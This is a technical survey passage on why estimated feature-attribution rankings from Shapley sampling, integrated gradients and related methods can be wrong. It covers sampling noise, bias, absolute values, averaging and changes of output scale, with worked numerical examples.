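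Much of this noise comes from the covariance. The contributions in each order add up to the same total, so the average covariance between features is negative, which makes their differences noisier. With two features, the correlation is −1. Drawing separate orders for each feature would remove the covariance and reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 1 to 0.71. The chance of a wrong ranking would then be 8% after 25 rounds and 0.2% after 100, but each round would take $2n$ evaluations instead of $n+1$.

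Sharing randomness is more clearly useful when the model's output is random. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, divide a robot's success on a task among blocks of its input, such as the camera images during one phase of the movement. Each evaluation is a new attempt at the task, which succeeds or fails. They use 128 random orders and give all attempts within an order the same random seed, so that luck tends to affect the attempts before and after adding a block in the same way. Even so, 128 orders are too few to rank blocks reliably when their attributions are close. If the difference between two blocks' contributions has a standard deviation of 0.5 per order, their true attributions must differ by about 0.07 for the chance of a wrong ranking to fall to 5%.

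### Comparing features on the same subset

The difference between two Shapley values has a simpler formula than either value alone. A subset that contains both features, or neither, has the same coefficient in both values and cancels. This leaves

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

Each term compares adding feature $i$ with adding feature $j$ to the same subset of the other features. In the running example, the only such subset is empty, so a single comparison, $v(\{2\})-v(\{1\})=0.2$, gives the exact difference between the two Shapley values.

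Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, use shared subsets to find the $k$ features with the highest Shapley values. Each round of their method, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), draws a subset size uniformly from 0 to $n$, then a random subset of that size. It measures every feature's contribution to that subset in the same way as Owen sampling.

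If the subset contains both features or neither, the difference between their contributions is one of the bracketed terms above. This happens in two thirds of the rounds, for any number of features. In the other third, the subset contains exactly one of the two, and the comparison is less direct. In the running example, the difference is 0.2 when the subset contains both or neither, and either 1.2 or −0.8 when it contains one. The standard deviation of the difference over all rounds is 0.58, and the chance of a wrong ranking falls to 4% after 25 rounds.

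The advantage can be much larger. In a product of ten features that each move from 0 to 1, the variance of the difference between two features is 11 times smaller with CMCS than with random orders. But sharing a subset can increase the noise if larger subsets raise one feature's contribution and lower the other's. Kolpaczki and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the covariance is usually positive.

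CMCS has almost the same mean squared error as permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations, because this error depends only on the variance of each feature's contributions. But in tests on models with 10 to 20 features, CMCS found the top features significantly better. Kolpaczki and colleagues measured this with the inclusion-exclusion error, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which every chosen feature's Shapley value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the $k$-th highest and every rejected feature's is at most $\varepsilon$ above it. Unlike top-k overlap, it barely penalises confusing two features with nearly equal Shapley values.

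Stratified SVARM and KernelSHAP were the two best methods by both measures, but in opposite order. The CMCS variants did less well on mean squared error, but few methods beat them at finding the top features. Accuracy on all the values therefore does not reliably predict accuracy on the top $k$. One reason is the covariance, and another is that an error in the estimated value of a feature far above or below the cutoff adds to the mean squared error without changing which features are in the top $k$.

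It therefore makes sense to concentrate evaluations on features near the cutoff. CMCS@K, a variant of CMCS, starts with 30 ordinary rounds. It then samples only two features at a time, one inside the current top $k$ and one outside, choosing the pair whose confidence intervals overlap the most. It stops when no interval inside the top $k$ overlaps one outside by more than a set tolerance. With $k=5$, plain CMCS needed 2.6 to 5.9 times as many evaluations to reach the same stopping condition. Replacing random orders with shared subsets saved only 9% to 25% of evaluations, perhaps because the condition uses each feature's confidence interval separately and so leaves out the covariance between estimates.

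Even the adaptive method can waste evaluations on models this small. The classifier for the Adult census data has 14 features and 16,384 subsets, but CMCS@K made about 31,000 evaluations on average, so many must have been repeats. Evaluating every subset once would have given the exact values, with fewer evaluations in six of the ten test cases. The method saves many evaluations on the German Credit model, which has 20 features and more than a million subsets but needed only about 16,400 evaluations.

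### Testing a ranking and deciding when to stop

A user who already has estimates and standard errors can test which part of the ranking is reliable. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, start by comparing the highest-ranked feature with all the others. If it passes, they test the second feature against those below it, and continue until a test fails. The procedure returns the number of ranks verified, which may be zero. A second procedure tests only whether the top $k$ features belong in the top $k$, regardless of order.

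The tests account for the winner being chosen after looking at the data. If the runner-up is the closest rival statistically, the gap between the two divided by its standard error must exceed 1.96 for an error rate of 5%, or 1.645 for 10%. All the verified ranks are correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate. This guarantee assumes that the estimates are unbiased, normal and independent of each other, with known variances.

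Goldwasser and Hooker checked this by explaining 30 predictions on each of five datasets, 50 times each. Even for the worst prediction in each setting, the share of runs with an error never exceeded $\alpha$. They used about 2,000 sampled subsets, the default in the SHAP software. On German Credit with $\alpha=5\%$, this was too few to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. Published lists of the top five features may therefore often include ranks that a second run would change.

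The independence assumption holds if each feature has its own random orders. With shared orders, the covariance is negative on average, and ignoring it can make a test declare a winner too often. For two nearly tied features with equal variances and a correlation of −1, the test would declare a winner 24% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Calculating the standard error from the differences between the two features' contributions in each order accounts for the covariance automatically.

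It is tempting to keep sampling until the ranking passes the test, but repeated testing gives noise repeated chances to produce a winner. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two ways around this:

- **StableSHAP** draws separate orders for each feature. When a test between two features fails, it discards their samples and draws new ones. It estimates how many it needs from the observed gap and variances, as $(z/\delta)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$ for each feature, where $z$ is the test's threshold. For the running example at $\alpha=10\%$, this gives 34 orders per feature.
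- **SPRT-SHAP** uses KernelSHAP and keeps all its samples. After every 1,000 subsets, it compares how well the data fit the observed gap with how well they fit a gap of zero, and stops when the ratio is large enough.

In the experiments, StableSHAP's worst error rates in ordering the top five features were 4% to 10% with $\alpha=10\%$, and 12% to 20% with $\alpha=20\%$. SPRT-SHAP's error rate never exceeded 8%, but it usually ran out of samples before it could verify the order of the top five. StableSHAP also made fewer ranking errors than sampling all features equally with the same budget, because it concentrates its samples on close comparisons near the top.

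These results are weaker evidence for near-ties. StableSHAP makes its tests independent by discarding old samples, but each new test is still another chance of error. With two almost tied features and $\alpha=10\%$, each attempt finds the right winner about 5% of the time and the wrong one about 5%. If the attempts continued indefinitely, the final ranking would be wrong in nearly half of the cases. SPRT-SHAP has a similar problem. Its ratio uses the best-fitting gap, so for two features the rule amounts to a fixed threshold for $z$, which random fluctuations would eventually cross. Limiting the number of samples reduces both risks, but the reported error rates leave out predictions for which the algorithm failed to finish in more than 10% of runs. A sensible rule would fix the maximum number of samples in advance and report any unresolved pairs as ties.

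### Repeatable rankings can still be wrong

If two features are nearly tied, repeated sampling runs will put them in different orders, which shows that their ranking is uncertain. Quadrature gives the same ranking every time, so repeating it won't reveal whether the ranking is wrong.

In the running example, the exact integrated gradients are 0.667 for feature 1 and 0.533 for feature 2. With three gradients, the left rule gives 0.370 and 0.385, so it wrongly ranks feature 2 first in every run. These rankings have a rank correlation of 1 with each other and −1 with the correct ranking. With four gradients, the rule gives 0.438 and 0.419, which is the correct order, so changing the grid can also expose ranking errors. Fixing the random seed of a sampling method likewise makes the ranking repeatable without making it more accurate.

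Even without quadrature error, attributions may contain other errors that recur each time they are computed. Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, use Owen's integral to divide a change in an industrial alarm score among possible causes. For linear causal models and quadratic scores, their quadrature gives exact Shapley values, apart from rounding. However, they have to estimate the causal model from the few measurements available after an alarm, so new measurements could change the ranking even though repeating the calculation on the same data would not. They therefore derive error bounds for each cause and, under certain conditions, a guarantee of finding the top $k$ causes.

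If feature $i$'s estimate is within $e_i$ of its true value and feature $j$'s is within $e_j$, the two cannot swap places when their true values are more than $e_i+e_j$ apart. The same applies to the earlier bounds for quadrature on networks with jumps in the gradient. These worst-case bounds can be too cautious, because the two errors affect the ranking only through their difference.

### When a biased estimator ranks better

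When features are ranked by signed rather than absolute value, underestimating every attribution by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Splitting the completeness gap equally among the features therefore can't correct such a ranking.

If the estimates for features $i$ and $j$ have biases $b_i$ and $b_j$, the gap in the swap formula becomes $\delta+b_i-b_j$, so the biases affect the ranking only through their difference. In the running example, the three-gradient left rule underestimates feature 1 by 0.296 and feature 2 by 0.148. The difference of 0.148 is larger than the true gap of 0.133, so the features swap. With a single midpoint gradient, the biases differ by only 0.083, so the order stays correct even though both estimates are far from the true values.

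Methods that simplify the calculation separately for each feature easily create biases of this kind. *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) proposes one such method, SHEAR, for neural networks. For each feature, SHEAR considers only the few others that interact most strongly with it and goes through all their subsets. The remaining error depends on the neglected interactions, which vary from feature to feature. Wang and colleagues sensibly test ranking accuracy separately from absolute error.

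An unbiased estimator can rank features less accurately than a biased one if its noise is large compared with the gap. Suppose we can evaluate only one gradient in the running example. Evaluating it at a random point $\alpha$ on the path gives an unbiased estimate, but the ranking is wrong whenever $\alpha$ is below $\sqrt{0.2}$, which happens about 45% of the time. The midpoint estimate is biased but always ranks the features correctly. Averaging the gradients at ten random points still gives the wrong ranking about 8% of the time.

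*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example from online experiments, where companies look for a quick measurement that predicts a slow one, such as customer lifetime value. Two candidate quick measurements have true scores of 1.0 and 0.8. Measuring the quick and slow outcomes on the same customers adds a bias of 1.0 to the first score and 0.4 to the second, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.8. An exact correction removes the bias but leaves the noise, so ranking the candidates equally well takes 16 times as many experiments. If the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.4, the biased ranking is wrong 2% of the time and the corrected ranking 31% of the time.

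This advantage depends on the bias favouring the better candidate. In simulations based on 262 real experiments, the uncorrected scores ordered 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for one correction that fully removed the bias. When Provenzano ran the simulation without the shared error, the uncorrected scores fell to 60%, behind all but one of the corrections. In feature attribution, there is no general reason to expect the bias to help. Anyone choosing an estimator for ranking should compare how often each one orders pairs correctly on cases with known values, instead of relying on bias or mean squared error.

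### How noise lowers rank correlations

Noise also makes two estimated rankings look less similar than the exact rankings are. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) addresses this problem in data attribution, which estimates how training examples affect a model. The usual test retrains the model on random subsets of the training data and correlates the outputs predicted by the attribution method with the actual ones. But retraining on the same subset gives a somewhat different model each time, so the actual outputs are noisy.

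Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to retraining divided by the variance of the expected output between subsets. If each output is an average over $R$ retrained models, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks from its true value $r$ to

$$r_R=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases the variance in the denominator of the correlation. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimate a median $\lambda$ of 3.43. At that value, even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one retrained model per subset, 0.77 with the usual five and 0.92 with twenty. Testing more subsets would not raise these limits.

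The correction, which goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904, estimates the noise from the spread between models retrained on the same subset. Vary and colleagues subtract its share from the observed variance and recalculate the correlation, which works with as few as two models per subset. To convert the result to Spearman's rho, they use

$$\rho=\frac6\pi\arcsin\frac r2,$$

which is exact if the predicted and actual outputs are jointly normal. The conversion was accurate to within 0.006 on average in each of 220 settings. They also correct a bias that arises from calculating rho on a small sample of subsets, using a formula that combines rho and tau. With this correction, 32 subsets gave the accuracy of 96. A list of all of a model's features is not a sample from a larger list, so it doesn't need this second correction.

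The correction for noise also applies approximately to feature attributions. Two independent runs with equal noise have a correlation of $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is now the sampling variance divided by the variance of the exact values across features. Each run's correlation with the exact values is the square root of that, so a correlation of 0.81 between runs suggests a correlation of 0.9 with the exact values. To estimate how well the exact values of two different methods correlate, we divide the correlation between their estimates by the square root of the product of their run-to-run correlations. If the estimates correlate at 0.5 and the run-to-run correlations are 0.7 and 0.8, the exact values correlate at about 0.67.

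Noise could account for much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found between explanation methods. If two methods estimated the same attributions, and each had noise variance equal to the variance of the true attributions across features, their correlation would be only 0.5. These formulas are for Pearson correlations, and converting the results to Spearman's rho is unreliable when a few features have large attributions and the rest are close to zero. The formulas also assume that errors are independent between runs. A quadrature rule gives the same result on every run, so its run-to-run correlation is 1 and the formulas don't correct for its bias.

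## How nonlinear transforms change rankings

People usually transform an estimator's output before ranking features by it. They take absolute values, set small scores to zero, average over many inputs or divide by a standard error. Even before computing attributions, they choose which quantity to explain, such as a probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Some of these steps cannot affect a ranking, but others can reverse it even if every attribution is exact.

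### Increasing functions of the final scores

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every final score preserves the ranking, so Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and top-k overlap don't change. Such functions include multiplying by a positive constant, exponentiating and, for positive scores, taking logarithms. Dividing by the total to express attributions as shares reverses the ranking when the total is negative. For example, attributions of 0.2 and −0.5 have a total of −0.3, so their shares are −0.67 and 1.67.

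Rounding and clipping are nondecreasing but not strictly increasing, so they can create ties. Rounded to one decimal place, estimates of 0.370 and 0.385 both become 0.4. Ties can greatly increase measured agreement. In the earlier example of two runs that agree only on the ten important features out of 100, setting the other 90 scores to zero in both runs raises Spearman's rho from about 0.27 to 1. The higher value may be more useful, but it depends on the threshold as much as on the estimates.

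Metrics that use magnitudes can also mislead. Suppose two runs score three features as $(1,2,6)$ and $(2,1,6)$. Their Pearson correlation is 0.93, and squaring the scores raises it to 0.99, while Spearman's rho is 0.5 both times. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe a related problem with structural similarity (SSIM), an image metric built from local means, variances and covariances. One popular test randomises a network's weights and counts low similarity between the original and new attribution maps as success. Binder and colleagues prove that maps of uncorrelated noise score almost perfectly on this test, so a noisier estimator can look better.

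### Absolute values turn noise into importance

A large negative attribution can matter as much as a large positive one, so many analysts rank by absolute value. This ranking differs from the signed one even without estimation error. The choice can also affect evaluation results. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which integrated gradients failed the randomisation test on unsigned attributions but passed it on signed ones.

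With estimation error, absolute values also introduce a bias. Suppose an estimate $X$ is normal with mean $\phi$, the true value, and standard error $s$. Taking the absolute value changes nothing when $X$ is positive and adds $2|X|$ when it is negative. Averaging over both cases gives the mean of what statisticians call the folded normal distribution:

$$\mathbb E|X|=\phi+2\,\mathbb E[\max(-X,0)]=\phi\Bigl[1-2\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\phi}{s}\Bigr)\Bigr]+s\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,e^{-\phi^2/(2s^2)} .$$

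For $\phi=0$ this is $0.80s$. The bias shrinks quickly as the true value moves away from zero.

| True value, in standard errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess, in standard errors | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.0008 |

Suppose feature A's estimate is normally distributed with a true value of 0 and a standard error of 0.5, and feature B has a true value of 0.30 that we know almost exactly. The absolute value of A's estimate averages 0.40 and exceeds 0.30 in 55% of runs. Squaring also puts A above B on average, because any unbiased estimate $X$ with true value $\phi$ and standard error $s$ satisfies $\mathbb E[X^2]=\phi^2+s^2$, whether or not it is normal. A's square therefore averages 0.25, and B's is 0.09.

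Feature A could be one that never affects the output if the estimates come from KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling gives such features exactly zero, so with that method A would have to raise the output in some contexts and lower it equally in others.

A common global score is the mean absolute attribution over a dataset, and averaging over more inputs makes its ranking worse. If each feature's true value and standard error are the same for every input, A's global score approaches 0.40 as inputs are added. A ranks above B 55% of the time with one input, about 85% of the time with ten, and nearly always with a thousand. Signed errors would cancel across inputs, but absolute values can't because they are all positive. Only more samples per input reduce the bias, and for a feature like A it falls as slowly as the standard error does.

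Goldwasser and Hooker ranked absolute SHAP estimates in their experiments. To keep the normal distribution that their tests assume, they flipped the sign of negative estimates and otherwise ignored the folding. They expect this to make virtually no practical difference, because the estimates for the highest-ranking features fall almost entirely on one side of zero. The table supports this shortcut for any feature at least two standard errors from zero, but not for lower-ranked features closer to zero.

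### Correcting the bias, and the limits of corrections

The squared estimate $X^2$ is too large by $s^2$ on average. Subtracting an unbiased estimate of the variance, $\hat s^2$, removes this bias and gives the corrected score $X^2-\hat s^2$. In the constructed example, the correction lowers the chance that A outranks B on a single input from 55% to 24%. However, the corrected score can be negative, and it is negative 68% of the time for a feature whose true value is zero. The correction also requires a valid standard error, which needs to be computed with some care when the sampled orders are not independent.

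Another way is to split the sample in half and multiply the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so

$$\mathbb E[X_aX_b]=\mathbb E[X_a]\,\mathbb E[X_b]=\phi^2,$$

with no need for a variance estimate. The price is more noise. For a feature with a true value of zero and normal errors, the product has twice the variance of $X^2-s^2$. Over a thousand inputs this is affordable. Feature A's average product is then 0 with a standard error of 0.016, well below B's 0.09.

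Both corrections estimate the squared attribution. Ranking by mean square can order features differently from ranking by mean absolute value, because squaring gives more weight to inputs with large attributions. No exact correction exists for absolute values. With normal errors, the average of any function of the estimate changes smoothly with $\phi$, but $|\phi|$ has a corner at zero, so no function of the estimate can be unbiased for every value of $\phi$. Multiplying the first half's estimate by the sign of the second half's gives a feature with no effect an average of zero, but it also shrinks real effects. If the true value equals the standard error of each half, the average is 68% of the true value.

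Noise from training the model causes a similar bias. *LLpowershap* (2024), a method for selecting features, adds five random noise features to the data. Tree models sometimes use such features, which gives them nonzero mean absolute SHAP values, so a threshold at zero fails to remove them. The method therefore uses Shapley values of the model's loss and keeps their signs. Noise features had lower values on test data than on training data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a published correction that shrinks SHAP values according to how well they agree with values from held-out data. It also proposes a pessimistic score that penalises features whose apparent importance is unstable, and reports that this lowers the scores of uninformative features with many distinct values. More precise Shapley values would not help in these cases, because the model does use the noise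 feature.

### Absolute values and quadrature error

Quadrature error has no variance, so taking absolute values adds no bias of the kind above. It also can't make any single error larger, since $\bigl||a|-|b|\bigr|\le|a-b|$, and it hides an error completely if the estimate has the right size but the wrong sign. However, an error that is the same for every feature doesn't change a signed ranking but can change a ranking by absolute value, because it makes positive attributions larger in size and negative ones smaller, or the reverse.

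A constructed function shows this:

$$F(x_1,x_2)=0.4x_1-0.5x_2+0.2x_1x_2,$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The exact integrated gradients are 0.5 and −0.4. The left rule with $m$ gradients underestimates both by $0.1/m$. With one gradient it gives 0.4 and −0.5, so feature 2 has the larger absolute value. With two gradients the features tie at 0.45, and from three gradients on feature 1 correctly ranks first. The signed ranking is right for every $m$.

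For the same reason, splitting the completeness gap equally among the features can change their ranking. With one gradient, the estimates here add up to −0.1 instead of 0.1, and adding 0.1 to each gives the exact values. But an equal split can also make a correct ranking wrong. If features 1 and 2 have correct estimates of 0.5 and −0.45, and a third feature's estimate is 0.3 too high, the split moves the first two to 0.4 and −0.55, which reverses their ranking by magnitude.

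Since every run gives the same result, the corrections for squared sampling noise have no effect on quadrature error.

### Transforming before or after averaging

Absolute values and squares are special cases of a general rule. If we average a curved function $g$ of noisy estimates, the result differs from $g$ of the average by approximately $\tfrac12g''(\phi)s^2$. Noise therefore raises a feature's average score if $g$ curves upwards and lowers it if $g$ curves downwards. Even a strictly increasing $g$, which preserves the ranking within each run, can change the ranking after averaging over runs.

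The exponential is a natural example because it turns a log-odds attribution into a multiplier on the odds. If an estimate is normally distributed with mean $\phi$ and standard deviation $s$, the mean of its exponential is $e^{\phi+s^2/2}$. The values in this table are hypothetical.

| | Value | Standard deviation | Exponential of the average | Average of the exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.48 |
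| Feature B | 1.3 | 0.1 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

B has the larger true value and ranks first in 62% of individual runs, but averaging the exponentials of the estimates puts A first. Averaging the estimates before exponentiating gives the right order.

Averaging ranks over runs has the same problem, because a rank is a nonlinear function of the scores. Suppose feature A's estimate is 1 in 10% of runs and 0 in the rest, while B's is always 0.05. A's average estimate is 0.1, twice B's. But B ranks first in 90% of runs, so its average rank is 1.1, while A's is 1.9.

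This bias is easy to confuse with a change in the quantity being estimated. If a feature's exact attribution is 1 for half the people in a dataset and −1 for the other half, its mean signed attribution is 0 and its mean absolute attribution is 1. Both are correct: the first measures which way the feature pushes predictions overall, and the second measures how much it moves them. Sampling more orders shrinks a bias from folding, but it does not remove the difference between these two means.

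Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, give a case where the same constant, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, is part of the true value being estimated. In a logistic regression with normally distributed features, the log-odds attribution of a feature with coefficient $\beta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ varies between people, and its mean absolute value is $|\beta|\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Estimation noise adds to this real variation and raises the mean. If the true attributions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean absolute estimate rises from 0.24 to 0.40.

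The same distinction applies to averages over baselines. Chen and colleagues note that a Shapley value under the marginal rule is the average of Shapley values computed with single baselines drawn from the data. If two equally likely baselines give a feature Shapley values of 0.5 and −0.5, its marginal Shapley value is 0. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.5, which measures how strongly the feature matters relative to a typical baseline.

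Averaging can also happen inside the value function. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example where the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the absent features. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities (0.5 and 0.982) and converting back to log-odds gives 1.05. The two procedures define different value functions and therefore different Shapley values.

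An estimator's expected value can fall between the two targets. Suppose the intended value function is the log-odds of the average probability, and we estimate each entry from a few random draws of the absent features. With one draw, the estimate is that draw's log-odds, so its average over many repetitions is 2. With two draws the average is 1.53, and it approaches 1.05 only as the number of draws grows. The estimator is therefore biased towards the average log-odds. A fixed baseline avoids this bias because there is nothing to average.

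### Dividing by the standard error

Dividing each attribution by its standard error gives a score for how confidently we can say the attribution is not zero. It is the wrong score for ranking features by importance because it can place a small, precisely estimated attribution above a larger, less precise one. For example, a hypothetical attribution of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5 scores 2, while one of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05 scores 6.

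More sampling does not fix the order. With permutation sampling, the standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt M$, so the score is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt M\,\phi_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Increasing the number of orders $M$ raises every score by the same factor, and the ranking converges to the ranking by $\phi_i/\sigma_i$ instead of by $\phi_i$. A feature that doesn't interact with any other has $\sigma_i=0$. If we add $0.001x_3$ to the running example, feature 3 gets an infinite score and ranks above features with several hundred times its attribution.

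The ranking also depends on the estimator. In the running example, random orders give features 1 and 2 equal standard deviations, so the scores preserve their ranking. Reverse pairs give both features a standard deviation of zero, which leaves the scores undefined. An adaptive method that samples one feature a hundred times as often as another multiplies the first feature's score by ten relative to the other's. Quadrature has no standard error to divide by.

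To be cautious about noisy features, one can rank by a lower confidence limit, such as $\hat\phi_i-1.96\,s_i$ for positive attributions. The penalty shrinks as the sample grows, and the ranking converges to the right one.

### When a change of output scale can reverse Shapley values

An analyst can also transform the model's output before computing attributions, for instance by explaining the probability instead of the log-odds. With a fixed baseline, an increasing transform $g$ replaces every entry $v(S)$ with $g(v(S))$.

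The earlier formula for the difference between two Shapley values shows when this can reverse them. Its weights add up to 1, so

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\mathbb E\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr],$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the other features. To draw it, pick a size uniformly from 0 to $n-2$ and then a subset of that size.

With two features, $S$ is always empty. The difference is $v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$, and an increasing transform cannot change its sign. The ranking by absolute value is safe as well, because

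$$\phi_1^2-\phi_2^2=\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr],$$

and the transform preserves the sign of both brackets.

With three features, the guarantee fails. Take this constructed model, with baseline 0 and every feature equal to 1 at the input:

$$G=2x_2+3x_3+2x_1x_3-x_2x_3 .$$

| Features present | $G$ | $G^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
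| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 16 |
| all | 6 | 36 |

The Shapley values for $G$ are 1, 1.5 and 3.5, which puts feature 2 ahead of feature 1. Squaring is strictly increasing for nonnegative outputs, but the Shapley values for $G^2$ are 9.33, 6.83 and 19.83, which puts feature 1 ahead. When feature 1 joins a random subset, the output is 0 or 5, depending on whether feature 3 is present. When feature 2 joins, the output is 2 or 4. The average outputs are 2.5 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2, but after squaring they are 12.5 and 10, because squaring increases the gap between 5 and 4 to 9 and the gap between 0 and 2 only to 4.

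Feature $i$ ranks at least as high as feature $j$ under every increasing transform exactly when, for every threshold, $v(S\cup\{i\})$ is at least as likely as $v(S\cup\{j\})$ to exceed it. A simpler sufficient condition is that adding $i$ never gives a lower output than adding $j$ to the same subset. This resembles what game theorists call desirability. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) studies methods that respect desirability and rank players using only the order of the coalitions from worst to best. Such a ranking doesn't change under an increasing transform, but it also ignores how much the outputs differ.

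Additive models satisfy the simpler condition. If the log-odds are a sum of separate contributions, adding the feature with the larger contribution always gives the higher output. For a logistic regression with a fixed baseline, the signed ranking of the Shapley values is therefore the same for log-odds and probability. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) proves a matching result for training data: if a dataset's usefulness is an increasing function of a sum of individual weights, choosing the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values is optimal for every $k$. In log-odds the features of a logistic regression don't interact, so one random order gives their exact Shapley values. That order therefore also gives the exact signed ranking for the probability, which would otherwise take many orders to estimate.

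The ranking by absolute value has no such guarantee. In another constructed example, the log-odds are −2 at the baseline, and three features contribute 2, −2.5 and 4.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, either rule | 2 | −2.5 | 4 |
| Probability, Shapley value | 0.301 | −0.245 | 0.643 |
| Probability, integrated gradients | 0.399 | −0.499 | 0.798 |

Feature 2 has a larger absolute effect than feature 1 in log-odds, but a smaller one in the Shapley values for probability. The signed order is the same in every row. Anyone who ranks a logistic regression's features by absolute Shapley value therefore has to state the output scale, even though the model is simple.

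### Integrated gradients on another scale

For integrated gradients, the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(g\circ F)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 g'\bigl(F(\alpha)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

where $F(\alpha)$ is the output at position $\alpha$ on the path. The transform multiplies all features' gradients at a given point by the same positive factor, but the factor varies along the path. If one feature matters more near the baseline and another near the input, changing the weights can reverse them, and two features are enough.

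The running example shows such a reversal. Taking the square root of its output changes the integrated gradients from 0.667 and 0.533 to about 0.49 and 0.60, so feature 2 ranks first instead of feature 1. The square root is steepest near the baseline, where the output is small and almost all of its change comes from the term $0.2x_2$. The Shapley values change from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.32 and 0.77, so feature 2 ranks first both times.

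In a logistic regression, the ratios between the features' gradients are constant along the path, so changing from log-odds to probability multiplies every attribution by the same number, as the last row of the table shows. Neither the signed nor the absolute ranking can change. In a neural network, the ratios vary along the path, so both rankings may change.

### How often the output scale matters in practice

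Kumar and Chandran measured the effect in logistic regressions with two independent, normally distributed features. They drew a million points per setting and compared the Shapley values for log-odds, for probability and for the yes-or-no decision. The two features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1.

| Average log-odds | Top feature differs, log-odds against probability | Sign of an attribution differs, log-odds against probability | Top feature differs, log-odds against decision |
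|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 10.7% | 10.8% |

The argument above that two features keep their ranking assumes a fixed baseline. Kumar and Chandran instead average the output over the absent features, so the value function for probability is not a transform of the one for log-odds. If both features are one unit above average, their log-odds attributions tie at 1. In probability, the feature with the larger standard deviation gets about 0.05 more, because learning its value removes more uncertainty about the output. When the features varied a hundred times less, the top feature differed between log-odds and probability for at most 0.11% of points, since the probability curve is nearly straight over a short range.

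Global rankings can change even if no individual ranking does. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescaled TreeSHAP's log-odds attributions to the probability scale, and the summary plots for the two scales ordered the important features differently. With a single baseline, the rescaling multiplies all of one person's attributions by the same factor. The factor differs between people because a given change in log-odds moves the probability less when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. In a constructed example with two features and baseline log-odds of 2, one person has attributions of 4 and 1 and another has 0.5 and −2. The features' mean absolute attributions are 2.25 and 1.5 in log-odds, but 0.09 and 0.18 on the probability scale, because the first person's probability was already near 1 and could hardly rise.

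The changes are much larger in language models. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to the logit (the raw score before normalisation), log-probability and probability of the same generated token. The comparison used 120 questions answered by OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks.

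| Scores compared | Spearman's rho between prompt-token rankings | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Only the last pair are monotone transforms of a single score, though Nguyen describes them all that way. A log-probability is the token's logit minus a term that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, which also changes with the input. The monotone pair had the lowest agreement, and the chain rule may explain why. If a token's log-probability rises steadily from −10 to −0.1 along the path, half of the rise in probability happens in the last 7%, so the probability attributions depend mostly on gradients near the input.

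Estimation error may also account for part of the disagreement. On the same model, the median completeness gap for the logit was 56% of the output change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen traced much of the gap to the choice of subnetworks, which changes abruptly along the path and causes jumps in the output that gradients don't capture. Holding the choice fixed lowered the gap to 17% at 200 steps. Removing the top-ranked tokens first had more effect than removing tokens at random for 91% of targets, so the rankings were not pure noise. Comparing the scores again with the choice held fixed, at several step counts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scale.

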